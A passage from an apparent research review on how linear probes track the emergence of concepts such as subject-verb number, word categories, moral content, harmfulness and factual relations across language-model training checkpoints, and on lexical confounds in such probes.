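On some other tasks, the gap between the probe's accuracy and the model's own accuracy existed before training. In prompts where one of two people gives something to the other, a probe on Pythia-6.9B identified the recipient with 93% accuracy at step 0. For questions about which of two numbers is larger, the probe's accuracy was 86% at step 0 and 100% by the end of training, when the model's own answers were 63% correct. The probe may have learned a value for each number from its token, so this last gap does not necessarily mean that the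 model compares the numbers but fails to output the result.

Even for subject number, u(are) − u(is) may already be related to number when the output is at chance, because a probe can place its threshold anywhere but the output always switches at log-odds of zero. In the first row of the invented example, the log-odds are −0.3 after plural subjects and −0.7 after singular ones. A threshold of −0.5 would separate them perfectly, but the output is "is" every time, so it is right only half the time. This could happen in the unigram stage if a model gives the more common "is" a higher probability after every subject. Researchers could measure how much of the lag comes from such a bias by fitting a threshold to the log-odds at each checkpoint.

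### Later unembeddings on earlier hidden states

If the unembedding limits the model's predictions early in training, replacing it with a later one should improve predictions from the same hidden states. He and colleagues tested this on Wikipedia text in nine languages. In Pythia-1B, switching to the unembedding from step 1,000 lowered the average next-token loss by 1.50 nats for hidden states from step 256 and by 0.15 nats for those from step 512. For hidden states from step 1,000 onwards, the best unembedding came from the same checkpoint or a nearby one. The output layer is therefore far from its optimum in the first few hundred steps, contrary to the simplifying assumption of Yang and colleagues.

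The averages mostly reflect languages that were rare in Pythia's training data. English makes up about 97% of the Pile but only 2.3% of the predictions in this test. The next table gives the gain from the best unembedding for several languages.

| Language | Share of predictions | Gain, states from step 256 | Gain, states from step 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2.3% | 0.05 nats | 0.06 nats |
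| Russian | 6.1% | 1.03 nats | 0.11 nats |
| Arabic | 8.4% | 1.77 nats | 0.15 nats |
| Thai | 12.8% | 2.54 nats | 0.22 nats |

For English, a later unembedding hardly helped, and the step-1,000 unembedding raised the English loss of step-256 states by 0.73 nats. A plausible reason for the contrast is that tokens in Thai or Arabic script are rare in the Pile, so their vectors need more steps to develop. Papadimitriou and Prince found that the vectors of frequent words and function words settle sooner than those of rare words. English verb agreement involves some of the most frequent words in the language, so a generally underdeveloped unembedding is a poor explanation for its lag.

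The swaps on agreement prompts suggest the same thing. If only the unembedding still had to develop, some later unembedding should choose the right verb from the step-512 hidden states, but no intermediate one did better than chance. Either the hidden states also had to change, or a preference for one verb form hid the information in those swaps too.

Replacing the step-1,000 unembedding with the final one raised Pythia-1B's accuracy on the 320 agreement prompts from 80.0% to 92.5%. When He et al. repeated the swap after rotating the final unembedding to match the step-1,000 one as closely as possible, accuracy fell to 56.6%. A rotation preserves every distance and angle between token vectors and changes only their orientation relative to the hidden states. Matching only the overall scale or the lengths of the vectors preserved almost all of the gain.

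The gain therefore depends on the exact orientation of the final vectors, not on the relations among them. It may still be real, because the hidden states and the unembedding share one coordinate system throughout training. The best rotation for 50,000 tokens could also turn u(are) − u(is) away from a useful direction. But the result is too fragile to support the claim that early hidden states already suit the finished unembedding. The improvements in next-token loss are more robust, because later unembeddings still worked best with the early states after the same kind of rotation.

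A further experiment suggests that the hidden states and the output layer had begun to align by step 1,000, when the model was already using directions that matter in the final unembedding. He and colleagues broke the final unembedding into a large set of features and picked the eight that contributed most to choosing the right verb. They then removed those eight directions from the step-1,000 hidden states, leaving the step-1,000 unembedding unchanged. This removed at most 1% of the length of the hidden states, but accuracy on held-out prompts fell from 78% to 50%.

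### When the unembedding reorganizes

He and colleagues followed the unembedding through training by fitting a variant of the sparse autoencoder to its weights at 32 checkpoints. Each feature is a direction shared by a group of tokens, and it can turn, grow or fade during training. They combined six measures of change, including how much the features grow or shrink and how far they turn, into a score that is high only when all six are high.

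In Pythia models with 160 million, 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, the score peaked between steps 512 and about 1,600 (0.4% to 1.1% of training). To check whether six unrelated measures could coincide this strongly by chance, He and colleagues shifted each one in time independently. The probability was 0.005 for the two smaller models and 0.04 for the largest. The window also appeared in 20 of the 21 sets of features they fitted to Pythia models. Its edges are approximate because the method uses fixed-width windows and Pythia has only two checkpoints inside this one. The fastest movement came slightly earlier, between steps 128 and 512, on simpler measures that use no features.

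OLMo-2-7B gives less clear results. Its score peaked between steps 9,000 and 28,000, which is 1% to 3% of its main training stage, but independent shifts produced an equally strong peak 12% of the time. Its unembedding also grew more gradually, over most of training. The model differs from Pythia in architecture, tokenizer, data and learning-rate schedule. The analysis also had no checkpoints before step 150. A narrow period of reorganization may therefore be specific to Pythia and its training recipe.

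The reorganization happens at the same time as word meaning appears in the unembedding. He and colleagues trained linear probes on the token vectors to recognize 35 broad categories, such as nouns for animals, from the lexical database WordNet. They scored the probes by balanced accuracy, which weights members and non-members of a category equally, so chance is 0.5. In Pythia-160M, the median score rose from 0.499 at step 0 to 0.874 at the end of training. All 35 categories were decodable by step 1,000, and 33 had their largest gain between steps 128 and 1,000.

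Little of the probes' performance comes from memorizing words. When no word could appear in both the training and test data, even with different capitalization, the final median was still 0.841. From step 512 on, the probes also beat a classifier that used only token properties such as frequency and length. The score at step 0 was at chance, so this structure is learned.

In Pythia-1B, the median category became decodable from the unembedding at step 512. At that checkpoint, subject number was decodable from the hidden states but absent from the output, even though the unembedding already had a good deal of lexical structure.

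The unembedding changes quickly early in training. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) compared it with the input embeddings in models that keep the two matrices separate. By step 20,000 of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model, the average cosine between a token's current and initial vector was 0.56 in the unembedding and 0.87 in the embedding matrix. The early difference was even larger in Pythia-1B. However, an unembedding that changes quickly can still be poorly matched to the hidden states it receives.

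### Training with a faster or slower unembedding

Checkpoints alone cannot show whether the unembedding's learning speed causes the lag. He et al. therefore trained four 31-million-parameter models from the same initial weights on the first 10 billion tokens of Pythia's data. In three, the unembedding's learning rate was 0.25, 1 or 4 times the baseline, while the rest of the network kept its usual rate. The fourth had the baseline rate, but its warmup, the period at the start of training when the learning rate climbs from zero to its peak, lasted 715 steps instead of 1,430.

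| Unembedding learning rate | Median step at which features peak | Step of greatest change in the features | Final validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25× | 128 | 2,048 | 3.405 |
| 1× | 64 | 1,024 | 3.381 |
| 4× | 32 | 512 | 3.369 |
| 1×, half the warmup | 64 | 1,024 | 3.350 |

A faster unembedding developed earlier and reduced the early loss. At step 128, the 4× run's loss was 1.20 nats below the baseline's and 2.08 nats below the 0.25× run's. By the end, all four losses were within 0.06 nats of one another.

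To measure the gap between decodability and output expression, He and colleagues compared a probe's accuracy with the model's at predicting whether the next token would be very common, fairly common, less common or rare. At steps 256 and 512, the gap was larger when the unembedding learned more slowly. It closed by step 1,024 at the 1× and 4× learning rates and by step 2,048 at the 0.25× rate. In the slowest run, replacing the step-256 unembedding with the step-512 one lowered the loss on step-256 hidden states by 0.91 nats, and this gain remained after rotation. In the fastest run, hidden states from each checkpoint had the lowest loss with the unembedding from that checkpoint.

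This is the best evidence that when a property appears in the model's output depends partly on how fast the unembedding learns. It comes from one run per setting, in models where the unembedding holds 42% of the parameters, compared with about 10% in Pythia-1B. The property tested is also a coarse word statistic, so the experiment does not show that a faster unembedding would remove the lag for subject number.

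Learning-rate warmup makes early changes harder to date. Pythia's warmup ends at step 1,430, while its unembedding is still reorganizing. During warmup, the learning rate at step t is t/1,430 of its peak, so the first t steps add up to about t²/2,860 steps at the full rate. This total is 92 by step 512 and 715 by step 1,430, so the amount of updating grows nearly eightfold while the number of steps grows only 2.8-fold. On a logarithmic time axis, change anywhere in the network could therefore appear to speed up in this period.

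He et al. found that halving the warmup left both dates in the table unchanged. We doubt this rules out warmup as a cause. At the points of greatest change in the first three runs, the total updating multiplied by each run's unembedding rate is 333, 367 and 367 full-rate steps. This suggests that the unembedding reorganizes after a roughly fixed amount of its own updating. In the run with half the warmup, the total reaches 367 at about step 724, midway between the checkpoints at steps 512 and 1,024 on a logarithmic scale. A shift of that size could easily go unnoticed. The shorter warmup did reduce the early gap between the probe and the output, and at step 512 the gap was smaller than in the 4× run.

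### Two readings of the lag

The results count against one version of the softmax explanation, in which the unembedding settles first and hidden states then align with the differences between its vectors. At step 512, the hidden states of Pythia-1B and 6.9B already separated plural from singular subjects, although the unembedding was still reorganizing and did not yet give the correct verb the higher logit.

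But next-token prediction can shape hidden states through an unfinished unembedding. For a single prediction, the direction in which a small change to h lowers the loss fastest is

u(correct) − Σ p(v) · u(v), summed over all tokens v

All the vectors in this formula come from the current unembedding, even when they are still random. Godey and Artzi (2026) point out in *Lost in Backpropagation* that hidden states can receive only the part of the logit error that passes back through this matrix. In the finished models they tested, 95% to 99% of the error vector's length does not pass back. Murugan (2026) replies in *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?* that training still uses the part that does not pass back, because that part updates the unembedding and so changes the feedback that hidden states receive later. When Murugan removed this part from the updates of a small byte-level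 model, validation loss rose from 2.26 to 2.89.

This feedback could make subject number decodable before the model chooses the right verb. A plural subject makes "are", "were", "have", "do" and many other plural verbs more likely. Each verb pair pushes the hidden states along its unembedding difference, and early in training these differences are nearly perpendicular. If 100 pairs contribute equally, the sum of their pushes has a cosine of only 0.1 with any one of them. A probe can use the whole sum, while the choice between "are" and "is" depends on a hundredth of it. The output would catch up with the probe as the unembedding differences turned towards a shared direction. This is our own sketch, and nobody has tested it on checkpoints.

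The theorems of Jiang and colleagues are compatible with hidden states developing before the output layer. In Theorem 4, the unembedding differences turn towards a direction that the contexts have already set. Theorem 5 describes the limit of infinite training, so poor alignment at step 512 does not contradict it. This flexibility also means that the lag does not support the theorems.

One experiment suggests that hidden states cannot adapt to just any unembedding. *Improving Low Compute Language Modeling with In-Domain Embedding Initialisation* (2020) froze either the input or the output vectors of an LSTM language model at random values. Performance fell modestly with frozen inputs and dramatically with frozen outputs. The output vectors apparently have to learn too, which fits hidden states and output vectors adjusting to each other better than one finishing before the other.

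The lag also fits the view that word statistics account for the decoding. Training may first have given plural nouns similar embeddings, and attention may then have carried a trace of them to the last word, along a direction unrelated to u(are) − u(is). The agreement prompts do not rule this out. In the first set, only the subject can be plural, so a probe could succeed by detecting a plural noun anywhere in the prompt. In the second set, every subject is a person and every singular second noun is a place or an object, so a probe could succeed by detecting a trace of a singular word for a person.

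The observed order was almost guaranteed under either explanation, because a probe with enough data does at least as well as the output at every checkpoint. The direction of the hidden states is more informative. Researchers could take the average difference between plural and singular states at step 512 and compute its cosine with u(are) − u(is) at every other checkpoint. If the cosine rises while the hidden-state direction stays the same, the unembedding is adjusting to the hidden states. If the hidden-state direction turns towards an earlier unembedding difference, the hidden states are adjusting to the unembedding.

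The 31-million-parameter models, whose checkpoints are public, allow a causal version of this test. The published comparison concerns the gap between the probe and the output, which can shrink because the output improves sooner or because decodability also changes. If number became decodable earlier in the run with the faster unembedding, that would be direct evidence that the output layer helps form the direction in the hidden states. If only the output improved earlier, the unembedding would mainly determine when the model can express information that its hidden states acquire independently.

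## Whether early probe accuracy reflects words or concepts

He et al. could estimate with some confidence when Pythia learned subject number because they tested the probe on nouns that were not in the probe's training data. Studies of broader concepts, such as morality and harmfulness, often lack such a test, and the words in their sentences can reveal the labels. A probe trained on such data scores well as soon as the model's hidden states separate those words. A fast early rise in accuracy then shows when the model learned the words, and the model may learn the concept much later or not at all.

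### How a probe can score well from vocabulary

The sentences "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman" come from a dataset that Reblitz-Richardson (2026) describes in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*. The probe has to tell morally loaded sentences from neutral ones, using the average hidden state of all the tokens in a sentence. At layer 0, where the hidden states are the token embeddings e(t), its score for a sentence of T tokens is

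w · (1/T) Σ e(t) + b = (1/T) Σ (w · e(t)) + b

Each word therefore contributes a fixed value, w · e(t), regardless of the rest of the sentence. The probe classifies the pair correctly if "betrayed" has a high enough value and "greeted" a low enough one. Testing on unseen words rules out memorized values, but the probe can still pass without any information about how words combine if the model's training has given "deceived" an embedding similar to that of "betrayed".

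Data in which the effect of a word depends on its context are harder. Suppose a probe must separate the morally sound "praised the rescue" and "condemned the massacre" from "praised the massacre" and "condemned the rescue". Write p, c, r and m for the values of "praised", "condemned", "rescue" and "massacre", and θ for the threshold. The probe needs

p + r > θ and c + m > θ

p + m < θ and c + r < θ

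Adding the first two gives p + r + c + m > 2θ, and adding the last two gives p + r + c + m < 2θ. No set of word values can satisfy both, so a probe at layer 0 gets at most three of the four phrases right. A probe on a later layer can get all four right only if the model has combined the verb with its object.

### Four onsets in one training run

Reblitz-Richardson ran linear probes on 37 checkpoints of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, one every 1,000 steps from step 0 to step 36,000. The four datasets contain 200 to 240 sentence pairs each. The onset is the first checkpoint where probe accuracy, averaged over all 16 layers, reaches 70%. The lexical floor here comes from a classifier on weighted word counts.

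| Dataset | Example of a contrast | Lexical floor | Onset | Accuracy at onset | Accuracy at step 36,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral words | betrayed / greeted | 86% | 1,000 | 76% | 96% |
| Sentiment | excellent / terrible | 80% | 2,000 | 79% | 98% |
| Compositional moral | lied to protect / lied to humiliate | 63% | 5,000 | 71% | 77% |
| Syntax | handed the finished / handed finished the | 59% | 6,000 | 72% | 77% |

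Probe accuracy for moral words reached about 95% by step 4,000, or roughly 8 billion tokens, and then barely changed. Reblitz-Richardson points out that the order of the onsets exactly matches the order of the lexical floors. The easier a dataset is to classify from its words, the earlier its onset and, broadly, the higher its final score. The early rise is therefore not enough to conclude that the model learned morality within its first few billion tokens.

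For moral words and sentiment, a word-count classifier would pass the 70% threshold without any language model. At step 1,000, the probe for moral words was still 10 points less accurate than this classifier, so the onset does not mark when the hidden states begin to provide more than the words themselves.

A different rule would change the order. Reblitz-Richardson also requires the compositional probe to beat its lexical floor by 10 points. If we applied this requirement to all four datasets, syntax would qualify by step 6,000, but moral words would need 96% accuracy, about their score at the end of the run. This rule is biased too, because a 10-point lead is harder to achieve close to 100%.

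The exact onset steps are also uncertain. Step 1,000 is the first checkpoint after initialization, so the moral words could have become decodable at any point in the first 2.1 billion tokens. The compositional onset is an average over four random splits, two with onsets at step 4,000 and two at step 7,000. The syntax onset of 6,000 comes from a single split, so we cannot tell whether the compositional or the syntax onset came first. The compositional test set has only 40 pairs, or 80 sentences, so an accuracy of 70% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points.

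### What the compositional pairs test

The compositional dataset was meant to remove the lexical shortcut. In "She lied to her parents to protect her younger brother today", the lie is kind. Replacing "protect" with "humiliate" makes it cruel, though the main verb is still "lied". Reblitz-Richardson excluded 47 strongly loaded words, such as "murder" and "torture", and wrote 50 pairs for each of four constructions. Each construction varies the motive of an action, its target ("the hungry stranger" or "the wealthy stranger"), its consequence, or the roles of the people involved.

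Any pair that differs in one word still provides a lexical cue, so the floor is 63%, not 50%. The main test is therefore transfer. Reblitz-Richardson trained a probe on three constructions and tested it on the fourth, which shares almost no contrasting words with the others. In the early checkpoints, transfer accuracy rose from 55% at step 0 to 67% at step 2,000, 78% at step 5,000 and about 82% by step 9,000, then levelled off. At the end of full training, after 2.2 trillion tokens, it was 84.8%, compared with 59.8% for the word-count classifier.

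Transfer accuracy passed 70% by step 3,000, earlier than the onset at step 5,000 in the table, probably because the onset is based on accuracy averaged across all layers, including weak ones, while the transfer scores appear to come from the best layer. Using the transfer scores shortens the delay between moral words and compositional pairs from 4,000 steps to 2,000.

The transfer result is good evidence that the hidden states contain something more general than word identity, but weaker evidence that the model combines words. A word-count classifier has no information about words missing from its training data, so it was bound to do badly. A probe could transfer between constructions by adding up how pleasant the words are, since "protect", "safe" and "innocent" all have pleasant associations and "humiliate", "hurt" and "guilty" have unpleasant ones. Even the construction about roles, which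 is meant to scramble lexical cues, includes a pair that differs only in "innocent" and "guilty". Averaged static embeddings would be a fairer baseline, and pairs like those with "praised" and "condemned" would be a stricter test.

Two results suggest that pleasantness is not the whole explanation. In the pair about bread for a stranger, "hungry" is the less pleasant word but belongs to the kinder act. Transfer accuracy was still at least 80% for every held-out construction, although this is evidence only if the score counts reversed labels as errors. The property was also easiest to decode in layers 8 to 10, which would be surprising if the embeddings already contained all of it. We think the model probably combines words by the end of training, but the step at which it starts is still unclear.

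Reblitz-Richardson did not run three standard controls: holding out every pair that contains a given word, rewording the test sentences, and building pairs whose surface features point to the wrong label. Reblitz-Richardson argues that transfer between constructions is a stricter test than all three. This is reasonable for the compositional pairs, but the probes for moral words and sentiment have no equivalent test.

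### Fragility and the scale of activations

Once probe accuracy has levelled off near 95%, it can no longer show whether the representation is changing. Reblitz-Richardson therefore measured fragility. He fitted a probe to clean hidden states, then added Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every dimension of the test states. The critical noise is the smallest σ, on a grid from 0.1 to 100, at which accuracy falls below 60%, and a layer is fragile if its critical noise is low.

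Only the noise along the probe's weight vector can change its answer. If every hidden state lies on the correct side of the boundary at a distance m, accuracy under noise is

accuracy = Φ(m / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With m = 1, accuracy is 98% at σ = 0.5, 84% at σ = 1 and 60% at σ ≈ 4. The critical noise is thus about four times the distance to the boundary. It can keep growing after accuracy reaches 100%, for example if the model stores the same information in several directions that the probe can add up.

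For moral words, the average critical noise rose to 18.3 by step 4,000 and fell to 4.7 by step 36,000, while accuracy barely changed. By the end, late layers also tolerated about seven times as much noise as early ones. However, doubling every hidden state would double the critical noise without changing what a probe can decode, and typical activations in this model are about eight times as large in the late layers as in the early ones.

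Reblitz-Richardson corrected for this by rescaling each layer's states to the same typical size at every checkpoint and fitting the probes again. The average critical noise then rose only slightly, from 13.8 at step 4,000 to 15.0 at step 36,000, so fragility also saturates after the correction. The ratio between late and early layers dropped to about two, and even that could come from differences in the shape of the distributions.

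We think a checkpoint study needs the corrected measure even if it follows a single layer. The paper recommends the raw measure for comparisons within one layer because it treats the scale as fixed there. But in the early layers, the raw critical noise fell from 8.6 to 1.4 between steps 4,000 and 36,000, while the corrected average did not fall, so the activations must have changed in size during training.

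One difference, from a fine-tuning experiment, remained after the correction. Starting from the step-1,000 checkpoint, Reblitz-Richardson trained one copy on fables and fairy tales, one on repeated statements such as "Stealing is wrong", and one on prose by Darwin. Probe accuracy was 74% or 75% for all three. The corrected critical noise was 1.37 for the copy trained on moral statements and 1.75 and 1.87 for the other two. This result is tentative because the confidence interval for the gap between the moral statements and the fables runs from 0.01 to 0.91, and each text had a single training run.

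Fragility also doesn't show whether a probe has detected a word or a concept. A probe that separates "betrayed" from "greeted" by a wide margin may only be distinguishing the two verbs.

### Harmful prompts at step 0

The first large study of this kind, *Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), ran linear probes on 360 checkpoints of LLM360's Amber. The probes covered five topics, including truthfulness and toxicity. Accuracy rose at the start of training and then fluctuated, and Qian and colleagues concluded that models can distinguish these concepts early in pre-training. However, they split each dataset randomly into training and test sentences and reported no word-based baseline. In one dataset, the probe had to tell ordinary sentences from copies in which 5% of the letters had the wrong case, which it could do from unusual tokens alone. Vocabulary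 could therefore explain much of the early rise.

Later work showed that such tests can mislead. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate harmful from harmless prompts in finished Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. Accuracy was above 98% on held-out prompts from the same datasets, but a simple classifier based on words and short phrases also scored above 95% in most cases. On other datasets, the probes' accuracy fell sharply, from 99.6% to 13.0% for one 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

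They then replaced the harmful content of prompts but kept the form, so a request about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes labelled only 8% to 37% of these harmless prompts correctly. When the prompts were reworded without changing their meaning, the probes labelled 83% to 100% correctly, so the probes had relied heavily on phrasing.

The 13.0% somewhat overstates the failure. That test set contains only harmful prompts, so a shifted threshold alone could produce a very low score, even if the probe's direction still ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones. A shifted threshold does not affect AUC, which depends only on that ranking.

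In *Harmfulness Directions in OLMo*, Pace, Maruyama and Pacchiardi used AUC to follow the same concept through 39 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. At each checkpoint, they built a probe by subtracting the average layer 15 hidden state of harmless prompts from that of harmful prompts. They did this for seven categories of harm, such as violence and privacy violations.

| Test prompts | AUC at the earliest checkpoints | Later course |
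|---|---|---|
| Held out from the same datasets | About 0.9 or higher | Stays near the maximum |
| Same meaning, different vocabulary | About 0.6 to 0.8 | Rises with sudden jumps |
| Harmful prompts and harmless versions with the same structure | About 0.5 to 0.7 | Rises more steadily |
| Harmful prompts and harmless versions with a new structure | High again in places | Irregular |

A probe on an untrained model can score above 0.9 because it can use the model's random token vectors as a lookup table. The difference between the average vectors for harmful and harmless prompts weights each word by how much more often it occurs in harmful prompts. Any threshold rule would therefore place the onset of the harmfulness concept at step 0 on the first test, while on the third test the concept would seem to develop during training.

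In the out-of-distribution test in the last row, only the harmless prompts had a new structure, so the probe could use the difference in style between the two classes. Testing on new data doesn't rule this out if the classes still differ in form.

Pace and colleagues also tried a direction for truthfulness, using statements about cities. Its AUC started much lower and rose gradually, perhaps because true and false statements about cities use similar words. A high AUC at step 0 therefore depends on the dataset as much as on the model. When they shuffled the labels for harmfulness 20 times, the average AUC was 0.51, but single runs varied widely at later checkpoints. A control with random labels needs many repetitions because one run can score well by chance.

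### Single words or whole classes first

These results could suggest that models always learn individual words before general categories. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025), which looked for features shared between checkpoints of Pythia-1B, supports this order for grammar. After about 1 billion training tokens, the features that mattered most for grammatical choices included detectors for single tokens, such as the ending "-ans". By 4 billion, more general features mattered most, such as one for nouns that denote groups of people.

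Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, averaged GPT-2 small's predictions after phrases such as "goes to the" and "gave to the", then measured how much the predictions differed from verb to verb over training. Verbs of motion and verbs of giving began to differ as classes about 50 steps before verbs within either class began to differ from one another. For two other classes, both changes started together. In a simulated learner that only counted the words after each verb, differences between individual verbs appeared first.

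Jian and Manning's result shows that a model can learn a category before it distinguishes the category's members. However, they measured the model's output, so the result does not establish when anything emerges in the hidden states. A verb's class is also a property of a single word, so their finding is compatible with meanings that depend on several words emerging late.

### Tests that make an onset informative

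A test of whether a probe reflects concepts rather than words must at least include unseen words. *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (2026) gives an extreme example of how probe accuracy can mislead without them. A probe identified which of ten shapes belonged to each noun in the training data with 99.2% accuracy, compared with 11.5% for shuffled labels, but the models' own accuracy on new nouns stayed at chance. The hidden states contained the associations, but the models had not learned a rule that extended to other nouns.

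A further test uses phrases and constructions that the model has not seen in training. In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) trained small models for 2,000 steps and sorted grammar questions by whether the key phrase, such as "this sketch", occurred in the training text. For five of six kinds of question, the models reached 80% accuracy 100 to 900 steps earlier on familiar phrases than on unfamiliar ones. At each checkpoint, the researchers also computed the average difference between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences in the familiar set and used it to classify the unfamiliar set. Separation clearly improved for three kinds of question, was already good early for one, and stayed close to chance for one type of subject-verb agreement. Measuring onset only on familiar phrases would have hidden these differences.

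The lexical floor should come from the same sentences as the probe score and include stronger baselines than word counts. *Structured but Silent* (2026) did this with 220 requests whose wording was misleading about what they required. Probes on Llama 3.1 8B were right 79% of the time, while classifiers based on words, short phrases or sentence embeddings were right about 62% of the time. The hidden states clearly added information beyond these baselines, although the comparison covers only finished models.

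Researchers also need to measure how accurate a probe can be from words alone at late checkpoints. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) compared each sentence with a paraphrase and with a sentence that shared most of its words but differed in meaning. At every depth of fully trained models, the sentence's hidden state was sometimes closer to that of the sentence with shared words than to that of the paraphrase. This was less common in later layers but did not disappear.

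Parallelism is useful alongside accuracy because it measures only how consistent the concept direction is across constructions. Training a probe on three constructions and testing it on a fourth is close to the transfer from red shapes to blue ones that Yang and colleagues analysed. Their formula also includes the scatter of the examples, so a probe can transfer better at a later checkpoint just because the classes have become tighter. For the moral pairs, researchers could compute the average difference between the kind and cruel versions in each construction, then take the cosines between the four directions at every checkpoint. If the cosines rose along with transfer accuracy between steps 2,000 and 9,000, the rise in accuracy would mark the formation of a shared direction. The comparison would still need crossed pairs or a static-embedding floor, because word associations alone can also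 make the directions parallel.

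## Whether timing follows exposure to the data or model-wide reorganization

Several concepts became decodable in Pythia at about the same time. A probe could decode subject number from the hidden states at step 512 and all 35 word categories from the unembedding by step 1,000. These are common properties of English, so the model may have been trained on enough examples of each by then. Alternatively, a change throughout the model may have made many properties decodable at once.

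If timing depends on exposure, a concept that needs N examples and appears once every k tokens should become decodable after about N × k tokens. A concept that needs the same number of examples but is ten times as rare should take ten times as many tokens. If timing instead depends on a model-wide change in geometry, concepts should become decodable around the time of that change, with frequency making little difference.

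A shortage of examples probably does not explain when subject number becomes linearly decodable. If an agreeing verb appears once per hundred tokens, a single Pythia training step contains about 21,000 of them, and the first 512 steps contain nearly 11 million. A shortage is much more plausible for rare facts, and the best evidence that exposure affects timing concerns facts.

### Linear maps for factual relations

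Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied 25 factual relations, such as the capital of a country or the mother of a person. A relation like this has no single concept direction, because each subject has its own answer. They looked instead for a linear map from the subject's hidden state s, in a middle layer, to the final hidden state o that produces the answer:

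o ≈ W · s + b

W is computed from the model, whereas a probe's weights are learned from labelled data. It is the average over eight examples of the derivatives of o with respect to s, so it describes how the answer, o, responds to small changes in the subject, s. The relation counts as linear if one such map works for nearly all of its subjects.

To test this, the researchers used the map in reverse. For "Miles Davis plays the", they calculated how s would have to change for the answer to become "guitar" instead of "trumpet", made that change and let the model continue. The causality score is the share of such edits that succeed. This is a more demanding measure than a probe score because the model's output has to change. It is also safer at early checkpoints than checking whether the map's answers match the model's, since a map can easily match a model that gives the same word for every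 subject.

Merullo and colleagues then counted how often each subject and its object appeared in the same training sequence. For OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B, they searched the training batches and tested eight checkpoints, from 41 billion to about 2 trillion tokens. For GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model trained on the Pile, they had counts only for the whole dataset.

The causality score correlated most strongly with the average number of subject-object co-occurrences (0.82), followed by the subject's frequency (0.66) and the object's (0.59). Scores averaged above 0.9 once the pairs in a relation had co-occurred about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for OLMo-1B. In the OLMo models, relations above their model's threshold were very likely to be linear at any checkpoint, including the first.

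Pairs can reach these thresholds at very different points in training. In OLMo-7B, a pair that appears once every 41 million tokens reaches 1,000 co-occurrences by 41 billion tokens, while a pair that appears less than once every 2 billion tokens never reaches that threshold.

*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that frequency also predicts whether a model can state a fact. This held in OLMo checkpoints from step 5,000 onwards, and the relationship strengthened during training. But a correct answer does not require a linear map. OLMo-7B named a star's constellation with 84% accuracy after only about 21 co-occurrences per pair, while the causality score for that relation was 44%.

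### Why the link is only a correlation

To show that exposure causes the linear maps, researchers would have to train models on altered data, which Merullo and colleagues could not afford to do. The available comparisons are each confounded. At a single checkpoint, frequent relations may differ from rare ones in other respects, such as how uniformly people phrase them. Within a single relation, exposure increases during training, but the model is also learning everything else. The similar frequency threshold across checkpoints makes training time alone an unlikely explanation, but it does not rule out differences between relations.

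The thresholds also apply to a relation's average count, which a few famous pairs can raise. The link between count and linearity looks weaker for individual pairs. Merullo and colleagues tried to predict each pair's count from the quality of the linear map, fitting the predictor on one model and testing it on another. On GPT-J, 76% of the predictions were within a factor of ten, compared with 57% for always guessing the average. On OLMo-7B, the figures were 68% and 67%.

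For eight commonsense relations, such as the outside colour of a fruit, the correlation between frequency and causality was only 0.42. Co-occurrence may be a poor measure of exposure for these relations, because a model can learn what a historian does from many sentences that never contain the phrase "researching history".

The first checkpoint, at 41 billion tokens, is also late. OLMo-7B had by then processed as much text as Pythia has by about step 19,500, well after grammatical number and most word categories became decodable in Pythia. If a relation was already linear at that checkpoint with 10,000 co-occurrences, we can't tell whether it became linear at 1,000 or at 9,000. Several frequent relations could also have become linear together in the first few billion tokens.

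The public checkpoints of another OLMo model, OLMo-2 1B, start too late to show some of its early learning. The first is at step 1,000, so *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) retrained the model from initialization and tested it every 200 steps. Before step 1,000, the model already relied on how frequent the names were when answering questions such as which of two countries is larger, so exposure to the data had already shaped its answers.

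### Features that start together

The best evidence for clustering comes from crosscoders, which extend the sparse autoencoder to several checkpoints. A crosscoder uses one shared set of active features to reconstruct the hidden states that all the checkpoints produce for the same token. Each feature has a separate vector for each checkpoint. The vector is long where the feature helps to reconstruct the hidden state and shrinks towards zero where it does not, so its length across checkpoints shows when the feature emerges or fades during training.

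Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B and tracked the length of each feature's vector over training. To check these timelines, they trained linear probes at each checkpoint to predict when a feature was active. The probes' error had an average correlation of −0.87 with vector length, so the timelines follow linear decodability fairly closely.

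Some features were present at step 0, weakened abruptly around step 128, recovered and then slowly faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000. A feature's vector before step 1,000 was also nearly perpendicular to its vector afterwards, and later changes in direction were more gradual. The changes around step 1,000 overlap with the period when He and colleagues found the unembedding reorganizing.

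The clustering may be less tight than it looks. Pythia has few checkpoints around step 1,000, so features that first appear anywhere between 1.1 and 4.2 billion tokens into training can seem to appear together. A crosscoder is also likely to miss rare concepts, which would appear latest if timing follows exposure. Ge and colleagues trained theirs on 800 million tokens, in which a pair of names found once every 41 million tokens would occur about 20 times.

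A change in direction does not by itself make a feature more decodable. If every feature rotated in the same way, a new probe fitted at each checkpoint would score the same before and after the rotation. The growth of the vectors is therefore better evidence of a shared onset than their change in direction.

Features that start together can mature at different times. In Pythia-6.9B, features that respond to the previous token arose around steps 1,000 to 5,000. Induction features, which help the model continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, mostly arose between steps 10,000 and 100,000. In Pythia-160M, features that a language model rated as more complex also tended to peak later, but the correlation was only 0.31, so complexity accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in when features peak.

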